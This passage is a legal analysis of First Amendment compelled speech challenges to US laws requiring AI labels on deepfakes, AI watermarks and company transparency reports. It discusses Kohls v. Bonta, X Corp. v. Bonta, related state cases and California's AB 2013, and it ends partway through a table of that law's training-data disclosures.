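# The compelled speech objection to AI disclosure, watermarking and deepfake laws in the United States

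## The objection and the tests courts apply to it

American states have begun to pass AI disclosure laws. Some require people to label AI-made political media, some require developers to publish facts about their systems, and some require image and video generators to mark what they produce. Opponents raise what lawyers call the compelled speech objection. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government from abridging the freedom of speech, protects the choice not to speak as well as the choice to speak, and a law that makes someone say "this was made with AI" dictates the content of that person's speech. The objection applies even when the label is true, because the speaker still did not choose to say it.

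Individuals, companies and advocacy groups have all raised the objection. Christopher Kohls, who makes satirical videos, raised it against California's laws on election deepfakes (audio, images or video digitally made or altered to look like a real record of someone) in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The social media company X Corp. and the AI developer xAI raised it against California laws that require public reports, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* and *xAI v. Bonta*. Advocacy groups supply much of the argument. FIRE, a free-speech group, describes the First Amendment as protecting "your right to speak and not to speak", and the Washington Legal Foundation (2025) writes of "state-sponsored ventriloquism". The objection is also raised against laws that are not about AI. *The Right Not to Speak* (Clay Calvert, 2026) makes the same case against the warnings that California requires on social media.

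Three kinds of AI law draw the objection. A labelling law requires speakers to add a statement to their own work, such as a sentence in a video that its maker would have left out. A reporting law makes a company publish a separate document but leaves the rest of its speech alone. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) explains that California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers to post summaries of the data on which they train their models. A marking law requires the maker of a tool to have its software put a watermark, hidden metadata or a visible label into files that other people create with it, and it is unclear whose speech such a mark is.

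In *The Law of Compelled Speech*, the First Amendment scholar Eugene Volokh argues that forcing speakers to include facts in a "coherent speech product", such as a newspaper, a parade or a fundraising pitch, is generally unconstitutional because it stops them from making what they wanted to make. He thinks forcing someone to disclose facts separately may be largely permissible. Courts have been less permissive about stand-alone reports, but the distinction helps explain why a label on a finished work provokes a stronger reaction than a separate disclosure does.

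### Does the law compel speech?

A judge starts with the compelled speech doctrine, which goes back to *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943) (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Compelled Speech*). The Supreme Court stopped a school board from expelling Jehovah's Witnesses who would not salute the flag, because no official may prescribe what people must profess in politics, nationalism or religion. The Court has since extended the doctrine to truthful statements of fact, so it may apply to a label such as "made with AI" even though the label expresses no belief. Chen observes in *Compelled Speech and the Regulatory State* that these extensions have led to some of the Court's most contested free speech cases.

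The leading case on compelled statements of fact is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina, Inc.* (1988). After a study showed that North Carolina's largest professional fundraisers kept well over half of what they collected for charities, the state required professional fundraisers to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what average percentage of receipts had gone to the charities in the previous twelve months. The Court struck down the requirement, even though the figure was accurate and donors would presumably have liked to know it. It held that making speakers say what they would otherwise leave out alters the content of their speech, and that compelled statements of fact burden protected speech just as compelled opinions do. A state therefore cannot defend a required AI label merely by showing that the label is true. Truth matters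 later in the analysis, mainly for commercial speech.

A law may still face less demanding review if it regulates conduct and burdens speech only incidentally. For example, a ban on race-based hiring can require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, and a state that regulates medicine can require doctors to tell patients about the risks of a procedure. The Congressional Research Service finds that the Supreme Court has been reluctant in recent years to apply this exception to disclosure laws. A law whose whole purpose is to require a statement to an audience is unlikely to qualify.

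### Is the speech commercial?

A law that compels a particular message regulates content, so courts by default apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test. The state's best chance of a less demanding test is to show that the speech is commercial. The Supreme Court's 1980 opinion in *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission*, as reproduced by Teaching American History, defines commercial speech as "expression related solely to the economic interests of the speaker and its audience". Another definition is speech that does no more than propose a commercial transaction. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) says that lower courts sometimes consider whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a specific product, and whether the speaker has an economic motive.

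Speech is not commercial merely because the speaker is paid. In *Riley*, paid fundraisers kept their full protection, and the Court added that even if the percentage they had to disclose was commercial on its own, it was no longer commercial once it was "inextricably intertwined" with a charitable appeal.

Judges also disagree about which speech has to be commercial, as the Congressional Research Service shows by comparing three rulings. A federal trial court in Colorado examined the compelled message itself, and found that notices to minors about the effects of social media did more than propose a transaction. In a case about health warnings for pornography sites, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Texas, examined the advertisements and web pages on which the warnings would appear. The Eleventh Circuit, in a Florida case, relied on the state's interest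 in informing consumers who trade their data for access to a platform. The disagreement matters for AI labels because the words "made with AI" propose no transaction, even in an advertisement.

### Central Hudson and Zauderer

If the speech is commercial, two tests compete. *Central Hudson* supplies intermediate scrutiny. New York's utility regulator had banned advertising that promoted the use of electricity, and the Court worked through four questions:

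1. Does the speech concern lawful activity, and is it free of misleading content? If not, the First Amendment does not protect it.
2. Is the government's interest substantial?
3. Does the regulation directly advance that interest?
4. Is the regulation no more extensive than necessary to serve it?

Saving energy was a substantial interest, and the ban directly advanced it. The ban failed on the fourth question because it also prohibited advertising for devices that would not have raised energy use.

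The lenient test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised for clients with claims over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. His advertisement promised that clients who recovered nothing would owe no legal fees, but it omitted that they might still owe court costs, which most lay readers would not distinguish from fees. Ohio disciplined him for the legal advice in the advertisement, for its illustration, and for the omission. The Court threw out the discipline for the advice and the illustration under a stricter test, and upheld the discipline for the omission under the lenient one.

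The reason lies in why commercial speech has protection in the first place. The Court protects it chiefly because consumers benefit from the information. An advertiser who wants to *withhold* a fact cannot draw much on that rationale, and so the Court called his interest in doing so "minimal". A disclosure rule survives under *Zauderer* if

- it requires "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms on which the speaker offers goods or services;
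- it is reasonably related to the state's interest in preventing deception of consumers; and
- it is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome.

The U.S. Supreme Court declined to consider whether Ohio had less restrictive means. It also accepted that a rule may address only part of a problem, and it did not require a survey to prove that readers would be misled when the risk was self-evident. Most disclosure laws that courts review under this test pass it.

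### "Uncontroversial" after NIFLA

For a long time the word "uncontroversial" had little effect. According to *The Demise of Zauderer* (2019), other courts applying the standard before 2018 had considered only whether the compelled information was true. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court considered a California law that required licensed clinics mainly serving pregnant women to post or hand out a notice. The notice said that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, and gave a telephone number. Many of these clinics existed to talk women out of abortion. The Court held by five votes to four that the challengers were likely to succeed, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra*. The ruling concerned a preliminary injunction, which blocks a law while the case continues.

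Nobody disputed that the notice was accurate. In the edited opinion on Open Casebook, the Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services instead of the clinics' own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic". The notice requirement failed even intermediate scrutiny because it did not cover most of the nearly 1,000 community clinics that also served low-income women, and because California could have run its own information campaign.

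Unlicensed centers had to give a separate notice stating that they had no medical license. The Court assumed that *Zauderer* might apply to this notice but still ruled against the state, which bore the burden of proof and had shown only a hypothetical harm. The Court also found the notice too burdensome, since a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry a 29-word government statement in as many as 13 languages.

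*NIFLA* left it unclear whether the topic of a disclosure must be uncontroversial or only the statement itself. Under the first reading, a challenger could argue that AI is itself controversial, so any label about it falls outside *Zauderer*. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, adopted the second reading in a case about content moderation, writing that a platform's policies might be controversial, but "the fact that they are what they are is not." The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, has been inconsistent. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that in 2019 it upheld a notice about cell phone radiation because retailers did not have to take sides in a heated political controversy, but later rulings in the circuit struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

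The second reading is more workable. The *NIFLA* majority said that it was not questioning "purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products". Almost any product can become a subject of political argument, so that assurance would mean little if a dispute about the product were enough to defeat it.

### How far Zauderer reaches

*Zauderer* named a single state interest, the prevention of deception. Courts still argue about whether the lenient test stops there.

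Several appeals courts say the test is not limited to disclosures that prevent deception. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that if a business has only a minimal interest in withholding a fact about its product, the point "seems inherently applicable beyond" cases of deception. This is the best argument for the broad view, because a seller's interest in withholding a fact is no stronger when the state requires disclosure to protect health than when it does so to prevent fraud. Courts have used this reasoning to uphold requirements for calorie counts in restaurants, country-of-origin labels on meat and notices that a product contains mercury, according to the Congressional Research Service.

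Supporters of the narrow view argue that because a state may ban misleading advertising, requiring a clarifying sentence is a milder remedy that gives the advertiser little to complain about. If the advertisement isn't misleading, they argue, the state is using it to carry a message the state could have published itself, or, as the Washington Legal Foundation puts it, taking "a cut of commercial advertising for its own priorities". Two Supreme Court decisions lend this view some support. In *United States v. United Foods* (2001), the Court declined to apply *Zauderer* to compulsory payments for mushroom advertising, observing that nobody had suggested the payments were needed to keep voluntary advertisements from misleading. In *Milavetz* (2010), it applied *Zauderer* to advertisements that promised debt relief without mentioning bankruptcy.

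The Court has never directly resolved this question. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe the narrow view as a minority position, though the trial judge in *xAI v. Bonta* relied on the same history when he chose *Central Hudson* over *Zauderer*. Other courts avoid the question by applying *Central Hudson* first and going no further if the law survives. The broad view still has limits. The Second Circuit has held that "consumer curiosity alone" cannot justify compelling even an accurate statement.

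### Strict scrutiny

If the speech is not commercial, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Laws rarely survive this test. Courts consider what else the state could have done, and there is nearly always an alternative to a disclosure law. The Colorado judge pointed out that the state could have informed minors itself or offered companies incentives to do so.

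Some disclosure requirements survive, however. Volokh notes in *The Law of Compelled Speech* that *Citizens United v. FEC* upheld a rule that television advertisements for or against candidates identify who paid for them. Some election cases use a variant called exacting scrutiny. Defenders of political AI labels can at least cite *Citizens United* as precedent.

### One sentence on two works

Suppose a state requires all realistic AI-generated pictures and video to carry the sentence "This image was made with AI." A furniture shop runs an advertisement with an entirely AI-generated picture of a sofa in a sunlit room.

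The law compels speech even though the required sentence is true, as *Riley* established. Most courts would call the speech commercial because the picture appears in an advertisement for a specific product and the seller has an economic motive. A court that followed the Colorado approach and looked at the label alone might hesitate. The sentence is factual, takes no side in any argument about AI, and at six words is too short to drown out the advertisement. If the real sofa differs from the one in the picture, a buyer could be misled, and the label passes *Zauderer* on either the narrow or the broad view of its reach. If the picture instead showed a cartoonish dragon lounging on a photographed sofa, nobody would be deceived about the furniture. The state would then have to meet *Central Hudson* on the narrow view, and on the broad view it would still need a better reason than consumer curiosity.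 It is also less clear that a sentence about a dragon concerns the shop's goods.

If the state requires the same sentence on a satirist's video in which a candidate for governor appears to confess, with a straight face, to having no policies, the first step comes out as before. The second step comes out differently because the video advertises nothing, and any money the satirist earns from it does not make it commercial. *Zauderer* therefore does not apply, and it no longer matters that the label is factual, uncontroversial and short. The state must justify interrupting a joke that may depend on viewers taking a few seconds to recognize it. Preventing the deception of voters may well count as a compelling interest, but a rule that covers obvious parody goes further than that interest requires. The state will also struggle to explain why a narrower rule or its own public information would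 not be enough.

The two cases diverge on whether the speech is commercial, which courts decide before weighing how useful the label is or how much it burdens the speaker. Both sides therefore spend much of their effort on that classification. If the court treats the speech as commercial, the state usually has to show that its rule is reasonable, rather than that it is the least restrictive one available.

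### Challenging a whole law or one use of it

The imagined statute covers both the shop and the satirist, and the court's response depends on the type of challenge. In an as-applied challenge, the satirist argues that applying the law to these videos is unconstitutional. A win protects the videos but leaves the labeling requirement in force for furniture advertisements. A facial challenge attacks the law as a whole. Outside free speech cases, the challenger must usually show that the law is invalid in every application. The First Amendment allows an easier route, called overbreadth, in which a court can strike down a law if a substantial number of its applications are unconstitutional relative to its "plainly legitimate sweep".

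A facial challenge is still hard to win, even under the easier standard. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws on content moderation, the Supreme Court warned that bringing one comes "at a cost", as the Congressional Research Service reports. A court must work out everything the law covers and compare the unconstitutional applications with the permissible ones. A satirist who challenges the whole labelling statute must therefore address its application to the sofa advertisement too, and every application that would be upheld under *Zauderer* counts against the challenge.

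## Labels on political deepfakes: Kohls v. Bonta and related cases

On July 26, 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a video titled "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" to X and YouTube. In it, an AI-altered version of Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". X's owner, Elon Musk, shared it the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal". On September 17 he signed AB 2839, aimed at people who distribute election deepfakes, and AB 2655, aimed at large platforms. Kohls sued that day, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

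### How AB 2839 worked

AB 2839 prohibited people from knowingly and with malice distributing election communications that contained "materially deceptive" content. The term meant audio or visual media intentionally created or altered by digital means, so that a reasonable person would wrongly take it for an authentic record. The law covered fakes of candidates if they were reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and fakes of election officials or voting machines if they were reasonably likely to undermine confidence in the result. The prohibition began 120 days before an election and, except for fakes of candidates, continued for 60 days afterward.

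Candidates, campaign committees and election officials could sue, as could any "recipient", meaning anyone who had seen or heard the content. The Babylon Bee's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025) adds that people who merely reposted a fake were also liable, and that a losing defendant had to pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

A safe harbor protected satire from liability if it carried a label reading "This ____ has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", with the type of media filled in. On a video, the label had to stay on screen throughout, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. In audio-only content, a voice had to read it at the beginning, at the end and at least every two minutes. Candidates who made deepfakes of themselves could use a shorter label. An ordinary person who posted a non-satirical deepfake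 of a politician was liable with or without a label. According to the Babylon Bee's memorandum, an early draft had exempted satire outright, and the state Senate removed the exemption after Newsom's post.

### The objection to the ban

Kohls objected to this law's ban on false political speech and to its label requirement, which made people state a true fact about their own work. Only the second objection is about compelled speech, but the ban matters here because its failure later helped to defeat the label requirement.

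Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839's ban provisionally in October 2024 and permanently, without a trial, in *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint because it punished fakes that might hurt a candidate but not fakes that might help one. Both sides accepted that strict scrutiny applied. California compared the law to the rules against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. Mendez relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against lying about military medals and rejected a general First Amendment exception for false speech. Under *Alvarez*, a state can punish lies that cause a recognized legal harm, but AB 2839 required only that harm be likely, and it counted harm to "electoral prospects", which defamation law does not cover. Mendez accepted that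 California had a compelling interest in the integrity of elections, but held that it had narrower ways to serve that interest, such as enforcing existing defamation law, banning only falsehoods about when and how to vote, or letting only injured candidates sue.

### The label in October 2024

California did not argue that Kohls's video was commercial speech, and Mendez found that it was not an actual advertisement. The label therefore forced a satirist to include a statement he would otherwise have left out, and so diluted his own message.

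That was enough for strict scrutiny, but Mendez also considered whether the label could survive two easier tests, exacting scrutiny and the *NIFLA* rule against unjustified or unduly burdensome disclosures. The label failed both because of its size. Mendez wrote that in Kohls's case it would cover the whole frame and make the video almost unviewable.

He left one part of the law in force, the spoken disclosure for audio-only recordings. He wrote that it might be compelled speech but was reasonable on its face and not unduly burdensome. In discussing alternatives to the ban, he also said that labeling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster". A legislator could fairly have concluded from the October order that the label's type size was its main problem.

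The exception for audio is hard to reconcile with the rest of the judge's reasoning. The satire label takes a little over four seconds to read aloud at an ordinary pace. Reading it at the start and end of a 30-second recording adds about nine seconds and gives away the joke before it starts. Neither side had raised the audio rule, so the judge had not heard this argument.

### How large the label would have been

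A hypothetical vertical phone video with ordinary dimensions shows how the size rule worked. The video is 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 pixels high, with captions in 180-pixel lettering. At that size, about 12 characters fit on a line, and each line needs 216 pixels of height including spacing. The sentence "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." then breaks into six lines, which take up 1,296 pixels, or 67.5% of the frame's height, for as long as the video plays.

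In 2025, Mendez compared the label requirement to the one in *American Beverage Association v. San Francisco* (2019), where the Ninth Circuit held that a required health warning filling 20% of a sugary drink advertisement was unduly burdensome. The label in the illustration fills more than three times that share, although some of the picture would show between the letters. It would also appear on political satire, which gets more protection than a soft drink advertisement.

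The burden depended heavily on the maker's design. If the largest caption in the same video were 60 pixels high, the label would fit on two lines and take up 7.5% of the height. A satirist could shrink the label by shrinking the captions, but then the state would be influencing the look of the whole video.

### The label in August 2025

By the time of the final ruling, the Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a lawyer who blogs about politics, had joined the case. California argued that their work needed no label because satire does not pretend to be an authentic record. Mendez disagreed, since people do mistake satire for fact. The Babylon Bee had supplied examples. Donald Trump once reposted one of its articles as real news, and USA Today consulted fifteen sources before concluding that "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" was a joke. California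 had itself argued in 2024 that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, and at the 2025 hearing its lawyer would not say whether the law covered that video. This uncertainty meant that satirists who wanted to be safe would have to use the label, and Mendez held that it also made the law unconstitutionally vague.

These examples also help California, because they show that some viewers would learn something from a label. But strict scrutiny requires more than that, and this time Mendez held directly that it applied to the label. He relied on *Riley*, *NIFLA* and a Ninth Circuit ruling for X Corp. over content moderation reports. He repeated that the label was too large, and added that "a mandatory disclaimer for parody or satire would kill the joke".

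California then offered to give up the size rule, arguing that the label would no longer be overly burdensome if the court struck that requirement and kept the rest. Mendez refused because, with the ban gone, the law would require labels on parodies but not on malicious, serious deepfakes. California had not shown that it had more reason to label jokes, or candidates' fakes of themselves, than to label other deceptive media. He struck down the audio disclosure, which he had left in place in 2024, for the same reason.

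### California's defense of labels

Mendez largely accepted California's broadest argument, that deepfakes threaten elections. He cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice resembling President Biden's told people not to vote. He also accepted research suggesting that political deepfakes can confuse voters and keep some of them from voting.

Second, the state compared its label requirement to campaign finance disclosure rules, many of which courts review under exacting scrutiny. Mendez replied that any law compelling noncommercial speech for the sake of transparency triggers strict scrutiny. That is too sweeping, since *Citizens United* upheld sponsor identification on political advertisements under exacting scrutiny, the less demanding test. His better answer was that satirists work in a creative setting, where a compelled statement intrudes on the work itself.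 Unlike a sponsor's name, which identifies the speaker, a manipulation label affects how viewers interpret what they are watching, and satire often depends on leaving that to them.

The third argument was about timing. The usual remedy for false speech is more speech, but California's expert testified that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too quickly for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert cited Community Notes, X's system for crowd-sourced corrections, and the chatbot Grok as corrections that already work at scale. Mendez found that California, which had the burden of proof, had not shown that the alternatives would fail.

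The timing evidence supports requiring a label better than a ban. A label reaches every viewer at the same moment as the fake, which no later correction can do. But people who set out to deceive voters are the least likely to attach one, so most of the burden falls on people who were not trying to fool anyone.

### A smaller label on all deceptive media

These rulings leave open whether a state could require a small, legible label on every realistic political deepfake, satirical or not. Such a rule would avoid the two defects that Mendez described most concretely, because it would not drown out the video or single out satire. He almost seemed to suggest a broader requirement when he faulted the remaining parts of AB 2839 for requiring labels from only a few kinds of speaker, when the state could have required them on deceptive media in general.

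The rest of his reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. Strict scrutiny would still apply, and the state would still have to show that fact-checking and public education are not enough. A small label can also spoil a joke. Kohls's practice weakens that point somewhat, since he put the word "parody" on nearly all of his Harris videos. A rule that he could satisfy with one word in a title would burden him little. But titles are easily lost when other people repost a video, so a state that wants the label to stay with the video will want it inside the frame, where satirists object to it most.

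Under the reasoning in the August 2025 decision, a requirement to carry a small universal label would probably still be unconstitutional as applied to a satirist. The state would have a better case against someone who posted a fake to deceive people rather than as satire.

### AB 2655 and the appeal

AB 2655, a separate California law, applied to platforms with at least a million users in the state. According to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), the law's main duties were to remove some election deepfakes within 72 hours of a report, label others, and give users a way to report them. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble challenged the law on several grounds, including free speech, but the case was not a First Amendment loss for California.

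Mendez decided the case under Section 230, the federal statute that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. He ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025, that removing a post is the work of a publisher, that adding a label is similar to editing, and that Section 230 bars states from imposing liability for either. Federal law therefore overrode AB 2655. In the *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), he expressly declined to rule on the free speech claims. Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert then settled their part of the dispute through the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), in which California agreed not to enforce the law against any platform that Section 230 covers, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

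| Date | Law | Basis | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2, 2024 | AB 2839, except the audio disclosure | First Amendment (preliminary) | Kohls, with no stated limit to him |
| August 20, 2025 | AB 2655 | Section 230 | X Corp. and Rumble |
| August 28, 2025 | AB 2655 | Agreement between the parties | All platforms covered by Section 230 |
| August 29, 2025 | AB 2839, all of it | First Amendment and vagueness | Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert |

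The permanent injunction in the last row protects only the three named plaintiffs from enforcement of AB 2839 by California's attorney general and secretary of state. Another satirist would have to bring a new case, in which Mendez's opinion would be persuasive authority but would not bind a different judge.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit on September 19, 2025, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers. (The page also states that the court never addressed AB 2655, which the judgment of August 20 contradicts.) The briefs concern only AB 2655, not the ruling on AB 2839, so the appeal may well end without any decision on labels for satire. X Corp. frames the question as whether Section 230 overrides AB 2655, and raises the First Amendment only as another ground for affirming. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), which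 filed a brief supporting the challengers, also describes the case as being about AB 2655. If the Ninth Circuit throws out the judgment, California's promise not to enforce that law also ends. The lawyers' page lists nothing after the challengers' brief of March 11, 2026.

### Hawaii, Montana and New Mexico

The Babylon Bee has since raised the same objection in other states. On January 30, 2026, it won a challenge to Hawaii's Act 191, together with Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident who wanted to post AI images of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a law that was harsher than California's in some respects. It carried criminal penalties and applied from February of each election year until the general election. The label had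 to match the size of the largest text on screen and stay visible throughout a video. Media made by altering existing footage also had to include a citation to the original.

Unlike California's safe harbor, Hawaii's was open to any deceptive media, serious or satirical, so the state was not singling out jokes. The court still rejected the label. It held that offering an exemption in return for a prescribed statement is a content-based regulation of speech, subject to strict scrutiny, and that the statement would alter the content and intended effect of the plaintiffs' work. The court quoted Mendez's line about killing the joke, and its reasoning did not depend on the label's size. This makes the small universal label less likely to survive a challenge, although Hawaii did not ask the court to consider one.

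The rest of the ruling followed the California pattern. The court found that Hawaii had a compelling interest in fair elections but had not shown that counter-speech, voter education or existing law would be inadequate. The state's own expert agreed that better media literacy helps people recognize political deepfakes, and objected mainly that teaching it would take more resources than a ban. The court answered that a state may not sacrifice speech for efficiency. It also found the law too vague, and too broad because it covered a private message to a single person. The injunction bars the state defendants from enforcing Act 191 and, unlike the final order in California, is not limited to the plaintiffs.

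Political groups, as well as comedians, can challenge these laws. Hansen reports in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment* that in September 2026 federal judge Susan Watters ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's election deepfake law. Charles (2026), in *Judge Blocks Montana From Enforcing This Law Against AI Deepfakes*, describes that law as a ban on undisclosed AI in political ads.

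The Babylon Bee sued New Mexico on August 11, 2026 over its statute HB 182. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the statute requires a disclaimer on certain political advertisements made wholly or partly with AI, including some satire. It also makes it an offense to distribute deceptive media within 90 days of an election with intent to mislead voters, but satire is exempt from that offense. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Babylon Bee sues New Mexico for outlawing AI to create political satire* (2026), a press release from The Babylon Bee's lawyers, says the disclaimer requirement applies all year and carries fines of up to $20,000. In its complaint, The Babylon Bee (2026) argues that falsity alone does not remove constitutional protection, and that satire often uses literal falsehood to make a true point.

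In California and Hawaii, people could avoid the ban on political deepfakes by adding a label, and the judges considered the ban and the label requirement together. New Mexico requires a label even from satirists its ban does not cover, so a court there may have to decide whether the label requirement is constitutional on its own.

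## Reports by companies: the X Corp. and xAI cases

California never argued that the satire in *Kohls* was commercial speech. Company reports are harder to classify. A report on a platform's moderation rules or a chatbot's training data describes a product, and customers may use it, like a list of ingredients, to decide whether they want that product. But the report is not an advertisement, and the company would rather not publish it. The outcomes of cases in California so far have largely depended on whether such a report counts as commercial speech.

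### AB 587 and its content categories

California enacted AB 587 in September 2022 for social media companies with annual revenues of at least $100 million. They had to post their terms of service and send the state's attorney general a report twice a year. Judge Milan Smith (2024), in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, reproduces the main provision. Each report had to state whether the company's terms of service defined five categories of content and, if so, how:

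- hate speech or racism
- extremism or radicalization
- disinformation or misinformation
- harassment
- foreign political interference

The legislature later added the distribution of controlled substances to these categories. Companies could choose not to adopt a category, but they had to report that choice. They also had to describe any policies meant to address the categories and count the posts they had flagged and acted on, broken down by category, type of media, and who or what had flagged the post. A company that left out or misstated required information risked penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

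X Corp. sued in September 2023, and the trial judge, William Shubb, refused a preliminary injunction that December. He admitted that the reports did not easily fit the usual definition of commercial speech, since they were not advertisements and companies had no economic reason to provide them. He still applied the lenient *Zauderer* test, following two appeals courts that had used it for disclosure rules in Texas and Florida, and found that the law easily met it. He reasoned that companies only had to identify their existing policies, and that a report does not become controversial just because it touches on a controversial issue.

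### Why the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny

The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision on September 4, 2024. Smith, writing for a three-judge panel, found that the reports proposed no transaction. The circuit had sometimes treated speech that proposed no transaction as commercial, for example in contract negotiations and in warnings on retail products, but that speech communicated the terms of an actual or potential deal. The reports on content categories also revealed whether a company believed a category should be defined and prohibited.

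The decision rests mainly on Smith's view that a platform makes a political judgment when it decides whether rhetoric from campus protests is hate speech, or whether posts about election fraud are misinformation. He held that writing the judgment into a company policy does not make it commercial. When California called AB 587 "only a transparency measure", he replied that the relevant question was "transparency into what?" He also rejected the argument that the information was commercial because customers might find it useful. On that theory, he wrote, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations, since some users would want to know them. He distinguished the Texas and Florida laws because they required disclosures about moderation in general and named no controversial topics.

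Because Smith classified the reports as non-commercial speech, strict scrutiny applied, and California did not try to show that the law could survive it. Smith suggested two narrower rules. The state could require a company to disclose whether it moderated certain categories without defining them, or to publish a sample of removed posts without explaining why it had removed them. He declined to say whether either rule would be constitutional. The first would still make a platform tell the public whether it moderates "misinformation", which is much of what he objected to in AB 587.

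X Corp. also succeeded with a facial challenge, which is usually hard to win. Smith allowed it because the reports raised the same First Amendment issue for every company the law covered.

Smith's reasoning is weakest where AB 587 asked for definitions that a company had already published. He accepted that a platform's existing terms and moderation policies may be commercial speech, and copying a definition into a report expresses no new opinion. He is more convincing about the state's choice of headings. Suppose a platform's rules ban "threats of violence" but use none of the state's headings. To complete the report, the platform must decide whether that rule is meant to address extremism, harassment, both or neither. Whatever it answers, it makes a statement about a contested term that it had so far avoided making.

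The decision rests on the definition of commercial speech, so it leaves largely unexamined how such reports put pressure on editorial choices. X Corp. argued that the reports would stir up public controversy and so push companies to change their moderation policies. A platform that must publish how many "hate speech" posts it removed may change its rules to get a more presentable number. Smith acknowledged in a footnote that companies would face a backlash however they moderated, but the panel did not decide X Corp.'s separate argument that the law interfered with editorial judgment. An objection based on the pressure to change moderation would apply to a much wider range of laws. If a state demanded the same statistics about spam, Smith's reasoning would give the platform little help, because the state would not be asking for political opinions. But having to publish them could still influence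 what the platform removes.

### What remains of AB 587

The panel ruled only on the provisions tied to the content categories. It expressly left open whether California could require reports containing the current terms of service, changes to them, and descriptions of how a company uses automated moderation and responds to user complaints. X Corp. had not appealed the requirement to post its terms publicly.

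The parties then settled. According to *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, California agreed that the category provisions violate the First Amendment, on their face and as applied to X Corp. It also agreed to pay the company $345,576 for the cost of its challenge. In exchange, X Corp. dropped its objections to the rest of the law. The court entered final judgment in March 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. A spokesperson for the attorney general told Courthouse News that the state would enforce the remaining requirements. Large platforms must still file a report with California, but they no longer have to organize it around the state's list of disputed topics.

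### New York's similar law

In December 2024, three months after the Ninth Circuit's ruling, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Stop Hiding Hate Act. Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk’s X challenging New York hate speech law* (2026) reports that the act makes companies reveal how they monitor five kinds of content: disinformation, harassment, hate speech, extremism and foreign interference in politics. It applies to social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Judge rejects Musk's X lawsuit over New York hate speech law*. X Corp. challenged the act in *X Corp. v. James*, in the federal trial court for the Southern District of New York, and a judge dismissed the suit on August 26, 2026.

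Those are the five original categories of AB 587, and the revenue threshold is the same. The statutes do not seem different enough to explain why X Corp. won in one state and lost in the other. The precedents differ more. A federal judge in New York must follow the Second Circuit, not the Ninth, and the Second Circuit had already written that a platform's policies may be controversial even if the fact that it has them is not. Shubb had said nearly the same thing in 2023. On this view, a platform that reports its definition of hate speech is telling users what its rules are, while the Ninth Circuit's view is that the platform is giving its opinion on a political question.

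The Second Circuit's position is more persuasive for definitions that a platform has already published than for statistics that a company must sort under headings the state has chosen, because those published rules bind users whether or not anyone agrees with them.

The New York court dismissed X Corp.'s suit, which ended the case in the trial court. In California, the Ninth Circuit had decided only that the company was likely to succeed, and the case then settled. An appeal in New York would go to the Second Circuit. If that court ruled for the state, two appeals courts would be in conflict over very similar laws, which is one of the main reasons the Supreme Court agrees to hear a case.

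### AB 2013 and training data

California's AB 2013 names no political topics. It requires the developer of any generative AI system available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used in its development. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints the twelve items that the summary must include, which fall into four groups:

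| Subject | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Origin | Sources or owners of the datasets; whether the developer bought or licensed them; when the data were collected; when the developer first used them |
| Contents | The number of data points, in general ranges if preferred; the types of data; any use of synthetic data |
| Legal status | Whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information, or aggregate consumer information |
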